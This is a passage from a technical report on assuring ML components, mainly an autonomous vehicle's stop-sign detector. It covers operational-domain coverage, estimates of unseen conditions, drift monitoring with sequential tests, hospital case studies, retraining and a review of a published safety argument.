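The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, an average of about 1,209 per class. Even if every image of a class showed a different combination, 519 of the 1,728 combinations would have no image. If each image showed a random combination, all equally likely, about half would have none. The real number is probably higher, because bad weather is rarer than good weather.

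Hawkins's data requirement DR5 is less demanding because it applies only to *viable* combinations. Direct sun glare in the thickest fog, for example, might not be viable. But the developer would have to exclude 30% of the combinations to have one image for each of the rest, and one image cannot establish a miss rate. With 30 images per combination, 1,209 images would cover only 40 combinations. Hawkins does not list the viable combinations. A reviewer should ask for that list, with a reason for each exclusion, because each exclusion assumes that the combination will not occur.

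A claim about pairs of values is more realistic. The six features have 183 such pairs, and each image covers 15 of them. If all values were equally common and independent, the roughly 240 images per class in the internal test set would include about 15 for each pair of rain and fog levels, but only about four for each combination of rain, fog and glare.

Larger combinations therefore have to be selected deliberately. Hawkins's verification set includes fog combined with an obscured sign in low light, because domain experts identified such combinations as difficult. Hawkins also used synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy-rain images. These fill empty cells in the table, but synthetic rain needs the same check against real images as artificial fog.

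Adding a forgotten attribute makes the shortage worse, because a seventh feature with three values would raise the number of combinations to 5,184. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that the car industry already uses classification trees to cover input spaces systematically, but describes an ODD as too complex for tree-like structures alone.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

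Good and Turing developed a way to estimate the probability of unseen events while trying to break the Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). The estimate needs only the number of observations, n, and the number of kinds that occurred exactly once, f₁:

$$P(\text{next observation is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

If 120 kinds of condition each appear exactly once in a log of 10,000 observations, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about 120/10,000, or 1.2%.

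This works because the next observation is about as likely to be of a new kind as the last observation in a shuffled log. That last observation is of a new kind only if its kind occurs nowhere else in the log. This is true of 120 of the 10,000 observations, so the chance is 1.2%.

A kind with only one sample is hardly better tested than a new one. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives a more general formula, by which the estimated chance that the next observation is of a kind seen only once before is twice the number of kinds seen exactly twice, divided by n. If 45 kinds occurred twice, that chance is 0.9%. Together with the chance of a new kind, this means about 2.1% of future observations would be of kinds with at most one sample.

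The shuffling argument assumes that the order of the observations does not matter and that the next one comes from the same distribution. Dataset shift calls that assumption into question. An estimate of 1.2% from a summer log does not show how often the vehicle will encounter snow in January. It supports only the claim that, if conditions stay as they were in the log, about 1.2% of observations will be of a new kind. The record needs to include the stability of those conditions as a separate assumption or monitored condition.

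The estimate can also serve as a baseline for a monitor. The operator should expect about 12 of the next 1,000 observations to be of a new kind. If 30 are, conditions have probably changed.

Camera frames also violate the independence assumption. If the vehicle passes a carnival float once and films it for 40 frames, the float doesn't count as a kind that occurred once. If the vehicle filmed each of the 120 rare conditions for 40 frames, f₁ and the estimate would both be zero. The operator should therefore count separate encounters instead of frames.

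Even with an enormous sample, the estimate can be too low. *Forking* (2026) finds it 6% to 14% below the measured share of new word sequences in text. The estimate was similarly low when the training text was split in two, so a shift between datasets was not the only cause.

The result also depends on what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied this approach to motion-sensor data. Describing the data by activity alone gave 14 states, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. With a still finer description, about 95% of the probability was in states with fewer than five samples. But Pal and colleagues calculated the 95% from the frequencies in their data, so it leaves out states that never occurred there.

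A coarse description, by contrast, can hide new kinds. If the log records only "pedestrian", a pedestrian with a disco ball does not count as new. The estimate is therefore suitable for unsampled combinations of listed attributes, but it cannot detect that an attribute is missing from the list.

### Koopman's argument about rare events

Koopman (2018), an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, argues that testing may never find most dangerous surprises. He compares two imaginary worlds after a billion miles of testing. In both, an unsafe surprise occurs every million miles on average.

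| | Fewer, more common surprises | Many rare surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Found in a billion miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| After fixing everything found | With luck, no surprises | A surprise every 1.01 million miles |

In the second scenario, a billion miles of driving and about a thousand repairs achieve almost nothing. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that such a heavy-tailed distribution could make it impossible to rely on a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

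The Good–Turing estimate can help show which world is closer to the real one. The tests find about 1,000 surprises in either world. In the first, almost all are of kinds that the tests found more than once. In the second, about 99% are the only one of their kind, so the next surprise will almost certainly be of a new kind.

The argument assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. If each also fixed nine related kinds, the distance between surprises in the second world would rise to about 1.11 million miles. To double the distance, each repair would have to fix about 50 kinds. General measures, such as braking for every obstacle whether or not the vehicle recognises it, might achieve this. But *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that rare problems differ in kind, so patching one does not fix the others. It also includes the objection that losses have an upper limit, since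 an insurer cannot lose more than everything it covers. That objection concerns severity, but Koopman's figures require only a large number of rare surprises, whatever their severity.

Other researchers reply that testers need not wait for rare events to happen. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes using a statistical model to search for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, so that more tests target rare failures. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues use simulation to estimate the probability of dangerous events. These methods can find a dangerous combination much faster than driving can, but the estimated probability depends on the distribution chosen for the simulation. A simulator can also vary only the attributes built into it, so these methods help most with unsampled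 combinations of those attributes.

The overall accident rate is useful evidence for a safety argument because it includes surprises that nobody has named, which could be a reason not to require a complete list of them. But the rate applies only to the conditions in which the vehicles drove, so an operator cannot assume that it will be the same in a new city. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, reports that the industry cites fewer severe crashes as grounds for deployment, but considers a net reduction in harm only a starting point.

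In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman accepts that developers need to catch only enough surprises to make the remaining risk tolerable, but expects this to take at least a decade, if it is possible at all. Meanwhile, companies use remote human assistants to deal with unfamiliar situations. This can work only if the vehicle detects when it needs help, and Koopman points out that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in these situations.

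### Why a monitor of listed attributes cannot see an unlisted one

The essay also gives an example relevant to the stop-sign detector. A vehicle should stop at a fixed stop sign and drive on when the way is clear, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. If a road worker is holding the pole, the vehicle should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The sign, pole and person are all ordinary, but the correct behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

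Suppose the worker is standing in good light on a dry day. A monitor of the conditions in the BSI table would record normal light and no rain, fog, glare, obscuration or damage. These are the best possible conditions, so the monitor would raise no alarm.

If hand-held signs become more common but the distribution of the listed attributes stays the same, a monitor that checks only those attributes will have the same alarm rate. A monitor without labels has the same limitation under a pure concept shift. An out-of-distribution detector examines the whole image, so it might flag a disco ball. It is less likely to flag a hand-held sign, because each part of the image resembles the training data.

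The other two omissions are easier to monitor. Software can check each combination of measured values against a table of the test data and flag any that do not occur there. A sensor can also flag a value outside the tested range. SACE gives the example of a car that uses its windscreen wipers' rain sensor to detect the edge of its domain. This is acceptable because the wipers switch to rapid mode before the rain reaches the permitted maximum.

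Some attributes are harder to measure. If ivy covers 70% of a sign and the detector misses the sign, the camera system cannot report how much of it is obscured, and the miss could be discovered only by checking a map.

The operator has to rely on incidents, missed signs and human reviewers to find unlisted attributes. Reviewers can look at a random sample of frames and note anything the description leaves out. As in the labelled audit, a sample of 299 frames has a 95% chance of including an attribute that appears in 1% of all frames. The chance of finding it is lower because the reviewers also have to notice it.

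### A specimen record

"Unknown conditions may exist" is true of every system, so a reviewer cannot use it to judge whether a deficit is tolerable. A more useful record lists where the developer searched for omitted conditions, which monitors would miss one, and what might still reveal it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Possible omission | The ODD description may lack an attribute, a value or a combination that affects the detection of stop signs on the planned routes. |
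| Class | Unclassified until somebody identifies the condition. |
| Claim | The description includes every attribute that the searches below found to affect detection. |
| Evidence | Comparison with ISO 34503, fault trees for missed and false detections, a review by two people from outside the team, and 10,000 logged encounters with stop signs. The last 2,000 encounters added no attribute. |
| Assumption | The vehicle will use only the routes in the log. Owner: the operator's head of route planning. Next review: 1 June 2027. |
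| Monitored condition | Share of the last 5,000 encounters with a combination that is new to the log. The estimate at release is 1.2%. Above 2%, the operator labels 100 of these encounters within 7 days. |
| Second monitored condition | Rain intensity, from the wiper sensor. Above the tested maximum, the vehicle goes into a safe state. |
| Deficit 1 (mild) | The test data cover all viable pairs of listed values but not all larger combinations. Action: test the 20 combinations that reviewers consider most difficult. |
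| Deficit 2 (severe) | Nobody has measured how many signs are more than 50% obscured, and SR1 can tolerate them in only about 0.3% of frames. Action: photograph every mapped stop sign before release. |
| Deficit 3 (ignorance) | An unlisted attribute could increase misses without triggering either monitor. Only incidents, missed signs at mapped positions and the monthly review of 299 random frames are likely to reveal it. Owner: the developer's head of safety. Expiry date: 1 June 2027. |

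### Models without a fixed domain

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no fixed ODD. The domain of a fully autonomous vehicle is also unlimited under ISO 34503, so C equals W in the diagram by Hodge and colleagues. Without a list of attributes, nobody can count combinations or support a claim that tests cover the domain. The developer can still limit the argument to one version and use of the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends stating when a safety case stops holding, in terms of the model version, the deployment context and capability thresholds. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly emphasises recent field data that can be traced to a version. Claims, assumptions, monitored conditions and labelled audits remain usable within such limits, but the deficit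 for unlisted conditions becomes one of the largest entries in the argument.

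## Setting alarms and responding to them in service

Most of the specimen records contain a monitored condition with a threshold and a response. In service, the operator needs enough staff to respond in time to every alarm these conditions raise, including the false ones.

### A complete monitored condition

The weather record gives a threshold for the predicted miss rate and a deadline for withdrawing the vehicle. It doesn't specify the data behind the threshold, how long a harmful change may last, or which claim an alarm puts in doubt. A complete entry would look like this:

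| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Predicted miss rate, averaged over the last 30 days |
| Reference data | The 1,000 test frames that gave the miss rate in each kind of weather, for the released version of the detector |
| Threshold | 4.2% |
| Allowed delay | 15 days from the day the rate passes 5% |
| Response | Withdraw the vehicle from the wettest and foggiest routes within 24 hours |
| Responsible person | The operator's safety manager |
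| Claim in doubt | The detector misses at most 5% of the frames that SR1 counts |

The allowed delay depends on the averaging period. Suppose the predicted rate has been 3.5% and worse weather suddenly raises it to just over 5%. The 30-day average passes 4.2% on the 14th day, and the withdrawal may take another day. A seven-day average would pass the threshold on the fourth day, but an ordinary wet week could also trigger the alarm.

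The right reference data depend on the purpose of the monitor. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team compares the number of runs with those in earlier years, because scan volume changes over time, and compares scanner settings and patient demographics with the development data. A reference that moves forward with time can hide a slow shift. If an operator compared each month's share of foggy frames only with the previous month's, the share could rise from 5% to 15% in ten small steps without triggering an alarm.

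Naming the claim helps whoever is on duty to respond to the alarm. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, reports that engineers often set alert rules by individual judgement and document them only in chat messages or personal notes.

### False alarms from repeated tests

An operator who tests for shift every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms (365 × 0.05) in a year without any shift. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% within two weeks and 99% within three months.

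Many monitors test a rolling window, so the results from successive days are not independent. Two successive 14-day windows share 13 days of data. The expected number of days with a false alarm is still 18 a year, but those days come in clusters. Five alarms in a row may look convincing even though they all come from the same few unusual days.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. A daily level of about 0.014% keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year to at most 5%. But the test becomes less sensitive. A shift that the original test would detect on 90% of days now triggers an alarm on only about 24%, assuming a one-sided test with a normally distributed result. If the daily results are independent, the average wait for an alarm rises from about one day to about four. The correction also covers only one year, and each further year can add another 5%.

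### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

A sequential test can limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use the same betting idea as the conformal test martingale, but bet directly on the model's errors. The stake starts at 1, and after t cases it is

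$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \big(1 + \lambda_i\,(z_i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

Here z_i is the loss on case i, between 0 and 1, and ε is the highest acceptable expected loss. The size of the bet, λ_i, can be any value from 0 up to but not including 1/ε, and may depend only on earlier cases. The operator raises the alarm when the stake reaches 1/δ. If the expected loss never exceeds ε, the probability that this ever happens is at most δ. This bound holds for any kind of shift, because the test uses only the losses.

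For SR1, z is 1 for a missed sign and 0 for a detected one, and ε is 0.05. Suppose the amended regulations from the earlier example have raised the miss rate to 8.5%. With the best fixed bet, about 0.74, each miss multiplies the stake by 1.70 and each detection multiplies it by 0.963. The stake reaches 20, the alarm level for a δ of 5%, after about 280 labels on average. At 50 labels a week, that takes just under six weeks, plus the delay in receiving labels.

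A shift that comes after a long period of good service takes longer to detect. If the detector first ran at a 4.7% miss rate for 1,000 labels, the same bet would shrink the stake to about 0.00002, and detection would then take about 1,300 labels instead of 280. Timans and colleagues reduce this problem with a rule that bets nothing while the average loss is at or below the limit. They can also restrict the calculation to recent cases, but warn that a short window makes false alarms more likely.

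They tested the method on images with a growing share of outliers, on satellite photographs taken after the training period, and on a ship's gas turbine as it wore out. Simply comparing the average loss so far with the limit produced false alarms. Their method had the shortest delays among those with a guarantee. These experiments set both ε and δ to 10%, so they allowed twice the error rate that SR1 does.

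The guarantee limits the chance of a needless stop, but not the chance of missing a harmful shift. If the miss rate rose only to 5.5%, even the best fixed bet would need about 12,000 labels to detect the change, which would take more than four years at 50 a week. The record should therefore state the expected detection delay for a specific shift as well as the false-alarm limit.

The order of the data matters too, because the expected loss must stay within the limit *given all the earlier data*. If the detector misses a sign in one frame, it will probably miss the same sign in the next. After a miss, the expected loss is then far above 5% even if the overall rate is 4.7%, and the guarantee no longer applies. Drawing frames at random from each week's log largely avoids this problem. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) discusses a similar failure in monitors that assume scores are exchangeable,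 meaning that their order carries no information. Overlapping data and adapting the model during use can both make the failure worse.

The guarantee also applies to each test separately. An operator with one test for each of 20 routes would need a limit of 0.25% per route to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The stake would then have to reach 400, which takes about twice as many labels.

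### Monitoring risk or monitoring the class of shift

A monitor based on losses responds to harm from any cause, whether fog, a new camera or an amended law. But it needs the correct answer for each case, and automation can remove the usual source of those answers. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that once radiologists stop reporting these images, audits of discrepancies between reports are no longer available. It suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the images.

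Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitor a deployed model's risk with a small number of true labels by having a second model label the remaining data. Suppose the second model's labels imply that the detector misses 6% of 10,000 frames. On 300 other frames, the detector misses 5% by the second model's labels but 8% by the auditors' labels. The corrected estimate is 6% + (8% − 5%) = 9%. The false-alarm limit holds however poor the second model is, because the true labels correct its bias. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with methods that use no labels, which rely on assumptions about the deployed model's calibration that are hard to validate.

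Their method monitors the average risk since release, which can hide a recent change. After a year at 4.7%, a jump in risk to 8.5% takes more than four weeks to raise that average above 5%, even if every error is known.

Monitoring by class of shift often needs no labels, at least for changes in the inputs. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) explain that changes in inputs and predictions serve as proxies for performance because correct answers are often unavailable. An alarm about one class of shift also suggests a response, such as changing routes when there is more fog or recalculating the permitted miss rate when there are more stop signs.

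However, the suggested cause can be wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, or because a software fault records active listeners as inactive. The researchers tried to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, without current labels. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

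| Assumption behind the estimate | Listening really fell | The software failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| The customers changed | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| The recording changed | 0.41 | 0.05 |

In both cases, assuming the wrong cause gave a worse estimate than assuming no change. An operator whose camera frames get darker has the same problem, since the cause could be winter or a faulty camera setting.

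With outcome data, a monitor can limit false alarms and still indicate a remedy. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, monitored models that predict whether borrowers will repay a mortgage early, using data on 1.3 million US loans. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, but the model may still rank borrowers correctly. Xu therefore tested how many borrowers repaid early separately from which ones did. The model needs recalibration if the number changes, and a review if its scores have become too weakly related to who repays early.

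During monitoring from 2016 to 2025, the monitor of the overall level raised an alarm in January 2018 for both a model retrained every year and one frozen in 2015. The test for a score–outcome relation below the permitted strength raised no alarm for either model. A more sensitive rule, which tests for any change in that relation, signalled a weakening for the frozen model in April 2018. That rule has a weaker guarantee, an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm. Xu also found that simulations with the relation held fixed reproduced 70% to 78% of the monthly variation in how well the retrained model ranked loans, so a team that investigated every dip in that measure would mostly find ordinary variation.

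A prior-probability shift changes the odds by a constant factor, but a concept shift can do the same if every borrower's odds of refinancing rise by the same factor. Xu's method therefore identifies the repair more reliably than it identifies the kind of shift.

If labels arrive soon enough, the decision to stop using the stop-sign detector should be based on its measured misses. Input monitors are better suited to giving early warning of known dangers, such as fog, and to guiding the investigation.

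### Evidence from hospitals

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of the two approaches on the same data. It used 239,235 chest X-rays, taken before and after COVID-19 reached a hospital group in Ontario, and a model for detecting 14 conditions. The model's average performance hardly changed during the first wave, but a label-free monitor raised an alarm after a delay.

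An average over 14 conditions can hide a decline in one of them. In simulated shifts, Kore and colleagues found that results for single conditions changed more than the average did. Their monitor needed many images to detect a shift. When they increased the share of male patients, samples of 500 images never gave a p-value below 0.1, and samples of 4,000 gave one below 0.05 only when the increase reached 40%. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 images. Kore and colleagues also did not correct for repeated tests, so some alarms could be due to chance.

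Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used alarms to trigger retraining. They simulated deployment with the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The model predicted death within two weeks, and each day a label-free test compared a 14-day window with earlier data. The test's threshold was a p-value of 0.01, which would give false alarms on five or six days over the 18 months studied.

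An engineer might not expect some of the shifts. A more sensitive version of a heart test caused no detectable shift at two hospitals, but changes in how often another hospital ordered two other blood tests caused two shifts. With those shifts, the model became worse at ranking patients with respiratory disease, and its AUROC fell by 0.12.

Subasri and colleagues report that retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and that it raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with an unchanged model. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model must have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing. That is surprising for a model that scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the main groups of diagnoses, so the direction of this result is more credible than its size. They also seem to have chosen the retraining settings using the same 18 months.

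The Mayo Clinic's report on live use describes two algorithms that dropped to zero runs a week. One stopped because somebody had changed the description attached to the scans, and the other because of a change in the technical systems. Counting the runs revealed both failures, which a test of image features could not have found because no images were reaching the algorithms.

Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, began to fail on scans from a new type of CT scanner. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, while the running average stayed below 5%. Each failure looked different to the staff who reported it, and they found only in the annual review that the new scanners often produced larger images and thinner slices than the algorithm could process. Without the algorithm's output, the median time to finish a case rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

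Neither of these problems led to confidently wrong answers, for which the evidence is more limited. *From model failure to system harm* mentions a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose false positives rose over time while its share of correct alerts fell. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions that a widely used sepsis-alert system was deactivated during the pandemic because it could not adapt to changing patient demographics.

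### When every alarm comes at once

In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of confirmation requests created a backlog, and some of the resulting delays added to the congestion. The company paused its service.

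Waymo had introduced the confirmation procedure early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. The company gives no figures for the procedure's capacity, but its account implies that the procedure relied on dark signals being rare enough to keep the rate of requests manageable.

A backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a team can answer 300 requests an hour and usually receives 100. If a power cut raises this to 500, the backlog grows by 200 an hour. After three hours, a new request has to wait two hours. While the cars wait for answers, they can block the road even if they recognise every dark signal correctly.

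A commentary from Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is difficult to resolve if the operator treats each vehicle as independent. The responses in the specimen records aren't independent either, because several require staff to label frames within seven days. A single storm could trigger the weather monitor, the out-of-distribution monitor and the map comparison on the same day. The operator's capacity to respond is therefore a premise that needs its own threshold, such as a maximum number of requests per hour, and a response that doesn't depend on the same staff.

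### Restricting use and finding the cause

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, and the sequential test can provide both. A stake of 10 could be the signal to label more frames, and a stake of 100 could be the signal to withdraw the vehicle. The lifetime chance of a false alarm is then at most 10% for the warning and 1% for the stop. In the example with an 8.5% miss rate, the warning would come after about 210 labels on average and the stop after about 430.

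Restricting use first gives the operator time to investigate. The Mayo team stopped sending its artery algorithm any image larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and developed a new model for the new scanners. A restriction has to appear in the argument, because it narrows the conditions the safety claim covers.

A restriction can also clear the alarm that prompted it. If the vehicle is taken off the foggiest routes, the share of foggy frames falls and the predicted miss rate drops below its threshold. That drop is not evidence that the routes are safe again, so the record should include the evidence needed to justify returning to them.

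The investigation should look for faults in the equipment and software before anyone changes the model. Leest and colleagues' 2025 review describes a drop in page visits by younger users that could have several causes. The right response would be to wait if the cause was a temporary marketing campaign, to retrain the model if it was a competitor's sale, and to repair the data if it was data corruption. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise treats retraining as an option once the cause is known, not as an automatic response to every shift.

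### Why retraining reopens earlier claims

Suppose the developer retrains the stop-sign detector with more foggy images. The miss rate in fog falls from 20% to 10%, but the rate in clear weather rises from 2% to 3%. With the service mix from the weather example, the overall rate falls from 5.7% to 4.8%. The weather monitor would still predict 5.7%, because its formula contains the old miss rates.

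| Part of the argument | What to do after retraining |
|---|---|
| Detection rates, overall and in each kind of weather | Measure them again |
| Formula and threshold for the predicted miss rate | Derive them from the new rates |
| Error rates used to estimate how common stop signs are | Measure them again |
| Threshold of the out-of-distribution monitor | Set it again for the new model and training data |
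| Agreement between labels and regulations | Check the labels of the new images |
| Number of stop signs on the routes | Keep the existing evidence if it is current |

The images that revealed the problem are useful for both training and testing the new model. The developer has to divide them between the two, because a good result on images the model was trained on is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones.

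Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 paper from the University of York, explain that even a small change in the data can affect a model unpredictably. The old safety case may therefore no longer be valid, and current practice would require the whole AMLAS process again. They propose to reduce this work in three stages:

1. During development, engineers derive the monitors from the argument, as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy do, and record the reason for each.
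2. After an alarm, people assess its effect on the argument. They may restrict the system's use instead of changing the model.
3. If retraining is necessary, engineers try to limit how much of the model changes, repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS and revise the monitors.

The inspiration is transfer learning, in which engineers keep large parts of a neural network fixed and retrain the rest. Picardi and colleagues suggest that old data and the fixed parts may not need new assurance work. This is easier to accept for the data than for the test results, because changing only the last layer can alter the output for any image. They acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for assuring such a model in part, or guidance on when to collect data and when to restrict use.

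Automatic retraining makes this problem occur more often. In the Toronto study, updating the model every 120 days gave the best results. If each update needed a new set of labelled tests and a new review, the reviewers could easily fall behind the updates.

### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), devotes clause 14 to measures during operation. Subclause 14.5 covers the "continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument". Other subclauses cover technical safety measures, preventing misuse, collecting field data and evaluating field risk. Subclause 14.8.3 groups retraining with re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment, which fits the view that a retrained model needs new evidence before redeployment.

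In medicine, *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European authorities stress continuous monitoring but do not specify how to detect declining performance. A manufacturer of a medical system must therefore choose its own tests, thresholds and delays, and justify them in the safety argument. Subasri and colleagues add that the rules do not clearly define which parts of a continually learning system may change after authorisation. Picardi and colleagues suggest that AMLAS could help developers comply with emerging frameworks, and cite a 2021 FDA action plan and a 2021 concept paper from EASA, the European aviation regulator.

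## Reviewing a published argument for a traffic-sign detector

The safety argument for the stop-sign detector, the source of most examples so far, is public, so anyone can review it. A reviewer looks for each decision that could make service differ from the tests and checks whether the argument records it properly. Hawkins explains that the document leaves some requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 unaddressed and shows only one pass through a process that a real project would repeat. The gaps below are therefore limits of an illustration and don't show that a real detector is unsafe.

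Hawkins gives five data requirements:

- **DR1:** The images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's own camera.
- **DR2:** Every sign in the images is one found on UK roads, as defined by the Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016.
- **DR3:** Each bounding box (the rectangle that marks a sign) contains the whole sign, including any hidden part.
- **DR4:** There are equal numbers of samples of every sign in those regulations.
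- **DR5:** The samples represent each viable combination of the listed weather, lighting, obscuration and damage.

Each requirement has a validation statement, a short account of how the developers checked it. The table covers these requirements and two later decisions.

| Decision | Possible shift | Where the document records it | Does the evidence bear on the shift? | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
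| German images for British roads | Covariate shift in the scenes; concept shift in which signs apply to the vehicle | DR2 and its validation statement | No. It concerns the signs, not the roads. | A claim about the detection rate on labelled British frames, and a severe deficit until it has evidence |
| A different camera, judged comparable | Covariate shift; concept shift in distance if the lens differs | DR1 and its validation statement | Partly. It covers resolution but not lens or mounting. | A claim based on filming the same signs with both cameras, and an assumption that the supplier will announce changes |
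| Removal of signs not used in Britain | Prior-probability shift; covariate shift if whole frames went too | DR2 and its validation statement | Only for surplus German signs, not for missing British ones | A list of British signs without images, recorded as a deficit |
| Equal samples per class | Prior-probability shift | DR4 and its validation statement | No. Equal counts do not show how common signs are in service. | A claim about sign frequencies on the routes, and a monitored condition for changes |
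| Rare wildlife signs merged | Prior-probability shift inside the merged class | Validation statement for DR4 | No. The total hides the individual signs. | A claim about the detection rate for each sign in the class |
| Manual labelling | Concept shift | DR3 and its validation statement | Partly. Random checks cover the boxes, not the legal meaning. | A claim that labels match current law, and a monitored condition for amendments |
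| Synthetic rain, fog and glare | Covariate shift from synthetic to real weather | Validation statement for DR5 | Weakly. It covers appearance, not difficulty for the detector. | A claim that miss rates on real and synthetic images agree |
| Weights reused from a truck | None directly, but unknown earlier training data | Justification in the development log | Yes, if the final tests use images that the truck's network never saw | A claim about where the truck's data came from |
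| Robustness up to 0.5 on a haze scale | Covariate shift; concept shift if fog hides the sign | Requirement MLR2 and a test result | Partly. Nothing links 0.5 to fog on the routes. | A visibility limit in metres, with a monitored condition |

The merged wildlife class creates a less obvious problem. Suppose the detector finds 97% of deer warnings and 70% of toad warnings. If nine in ten of the merged samples show deer, it finds 94.3% of the class. On a route with equal numbers of each, it finds 83.5%. The different mix of signs within the class changes P(X|Y), so this is not a pure prior-probability shift for the merged class.

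A later labelling team might also interpret DR3 differently. If the team boxes only the visible half of a half-hidden sign, a detection that exactly encloses the whole sign will overlap the new label by only 50% and may count as an error.

### German images for British roads

DR2 keeps non-British signs out of the data, but it does not ensure that all British signs are included. DR4 should ensure that, but a sign that exists only in Britain cannot appear in images from German roads, and the validation statements do not mention adding any. This matters little for stop signs, which are red octagons with the same word in both countries, but more for give-way signs, which have words on them in Britain but not in Germany. The check for non-British signs also would not remove a sign that reads 50, because both countries use it, although in different units.

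German and British roads differ even where the signs are the same. Traffic keeps right in Germany, so most signs for a driver stand on the right. A detector trained there might learn that a stop sign on the right of the frame is usually on the planned path. In Britain, where traffic keeps left, such a sign is more likely to belong to another road. If so, the correct answer for similar frames has changed. This is a concept shift, and removing German-only signs cannot correct it.

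Tests in other countries suggest that the loss of accuracy is hard to predict. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, combined images of 454 kinds of sign from around the world. For each of nine countries, they trained models without any images from that country and then tested them on its signs. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, correctly classified 94.9% of German images but only 84.6% of Polish ones. CLIP, a model that also learns from text, did better on Polish images (97.2%) than on German ones (94.3%). A reviewer cannot take an expected British detection rate from these results, because Britain was not among the nine countries, the models had training data from many countries, and they only had to classify signs that someone had already cropped from the scene.

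The developer has to label British frames, and the number needed depends on how far the detection rate is above SR1's limit of 95%. If the detector finds the sign in 97% of frames, about 280 independent frames are enough to put the lower end of the 95% interval at that limit. At the 95.3% used in earlier examples, it would take about 19,000.

A reviewer should also ask which German dataset the developers used. Hawkins doesn't name it, but the description fits the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which Zhao and colleagues list with 51,839 images and 43 classes. That benchmark consists of close crops of single signs. If the developers used it, a reviewer cannot tell from its images whether the detector finds a small sign in a whole street scene.

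### The comparable camera

A footnote to DR1 says the images should reflect the type of camera and its mounting position. The validation statement says the vehicle has a different camera with comparable performance and identical resolution, but does not mention the mounting position.

Cameras with the same resolution can produce different images, because the lens determines how wide a view the pixels cover. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a sign 75 centimetres wide and 80 metres away is about 16 pixels wide with a 60-degree lens and about 9 with a 90-degree lens. Small signs are harder to recognise. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, all 19 models did worse on crops smaller than 30 × 30 pixels. ResNet50's accuracy, for example, was 92.6% overall but 87.7% on those crops.

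The lens also affects distance estimates. A sign 16 pixels wide is about 80 metres away with the first lens but only 45 metres away with the second. A component that learned to judge distance from apparent size with the first lens would therefore place the sign 35 metres too far away when used with the second. Hawkins's third safety requirement, SR3, allows an error of 1.2 metres. "Comparable" should therefore refer to specific properties, including the field of view.

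### Synthetic weather

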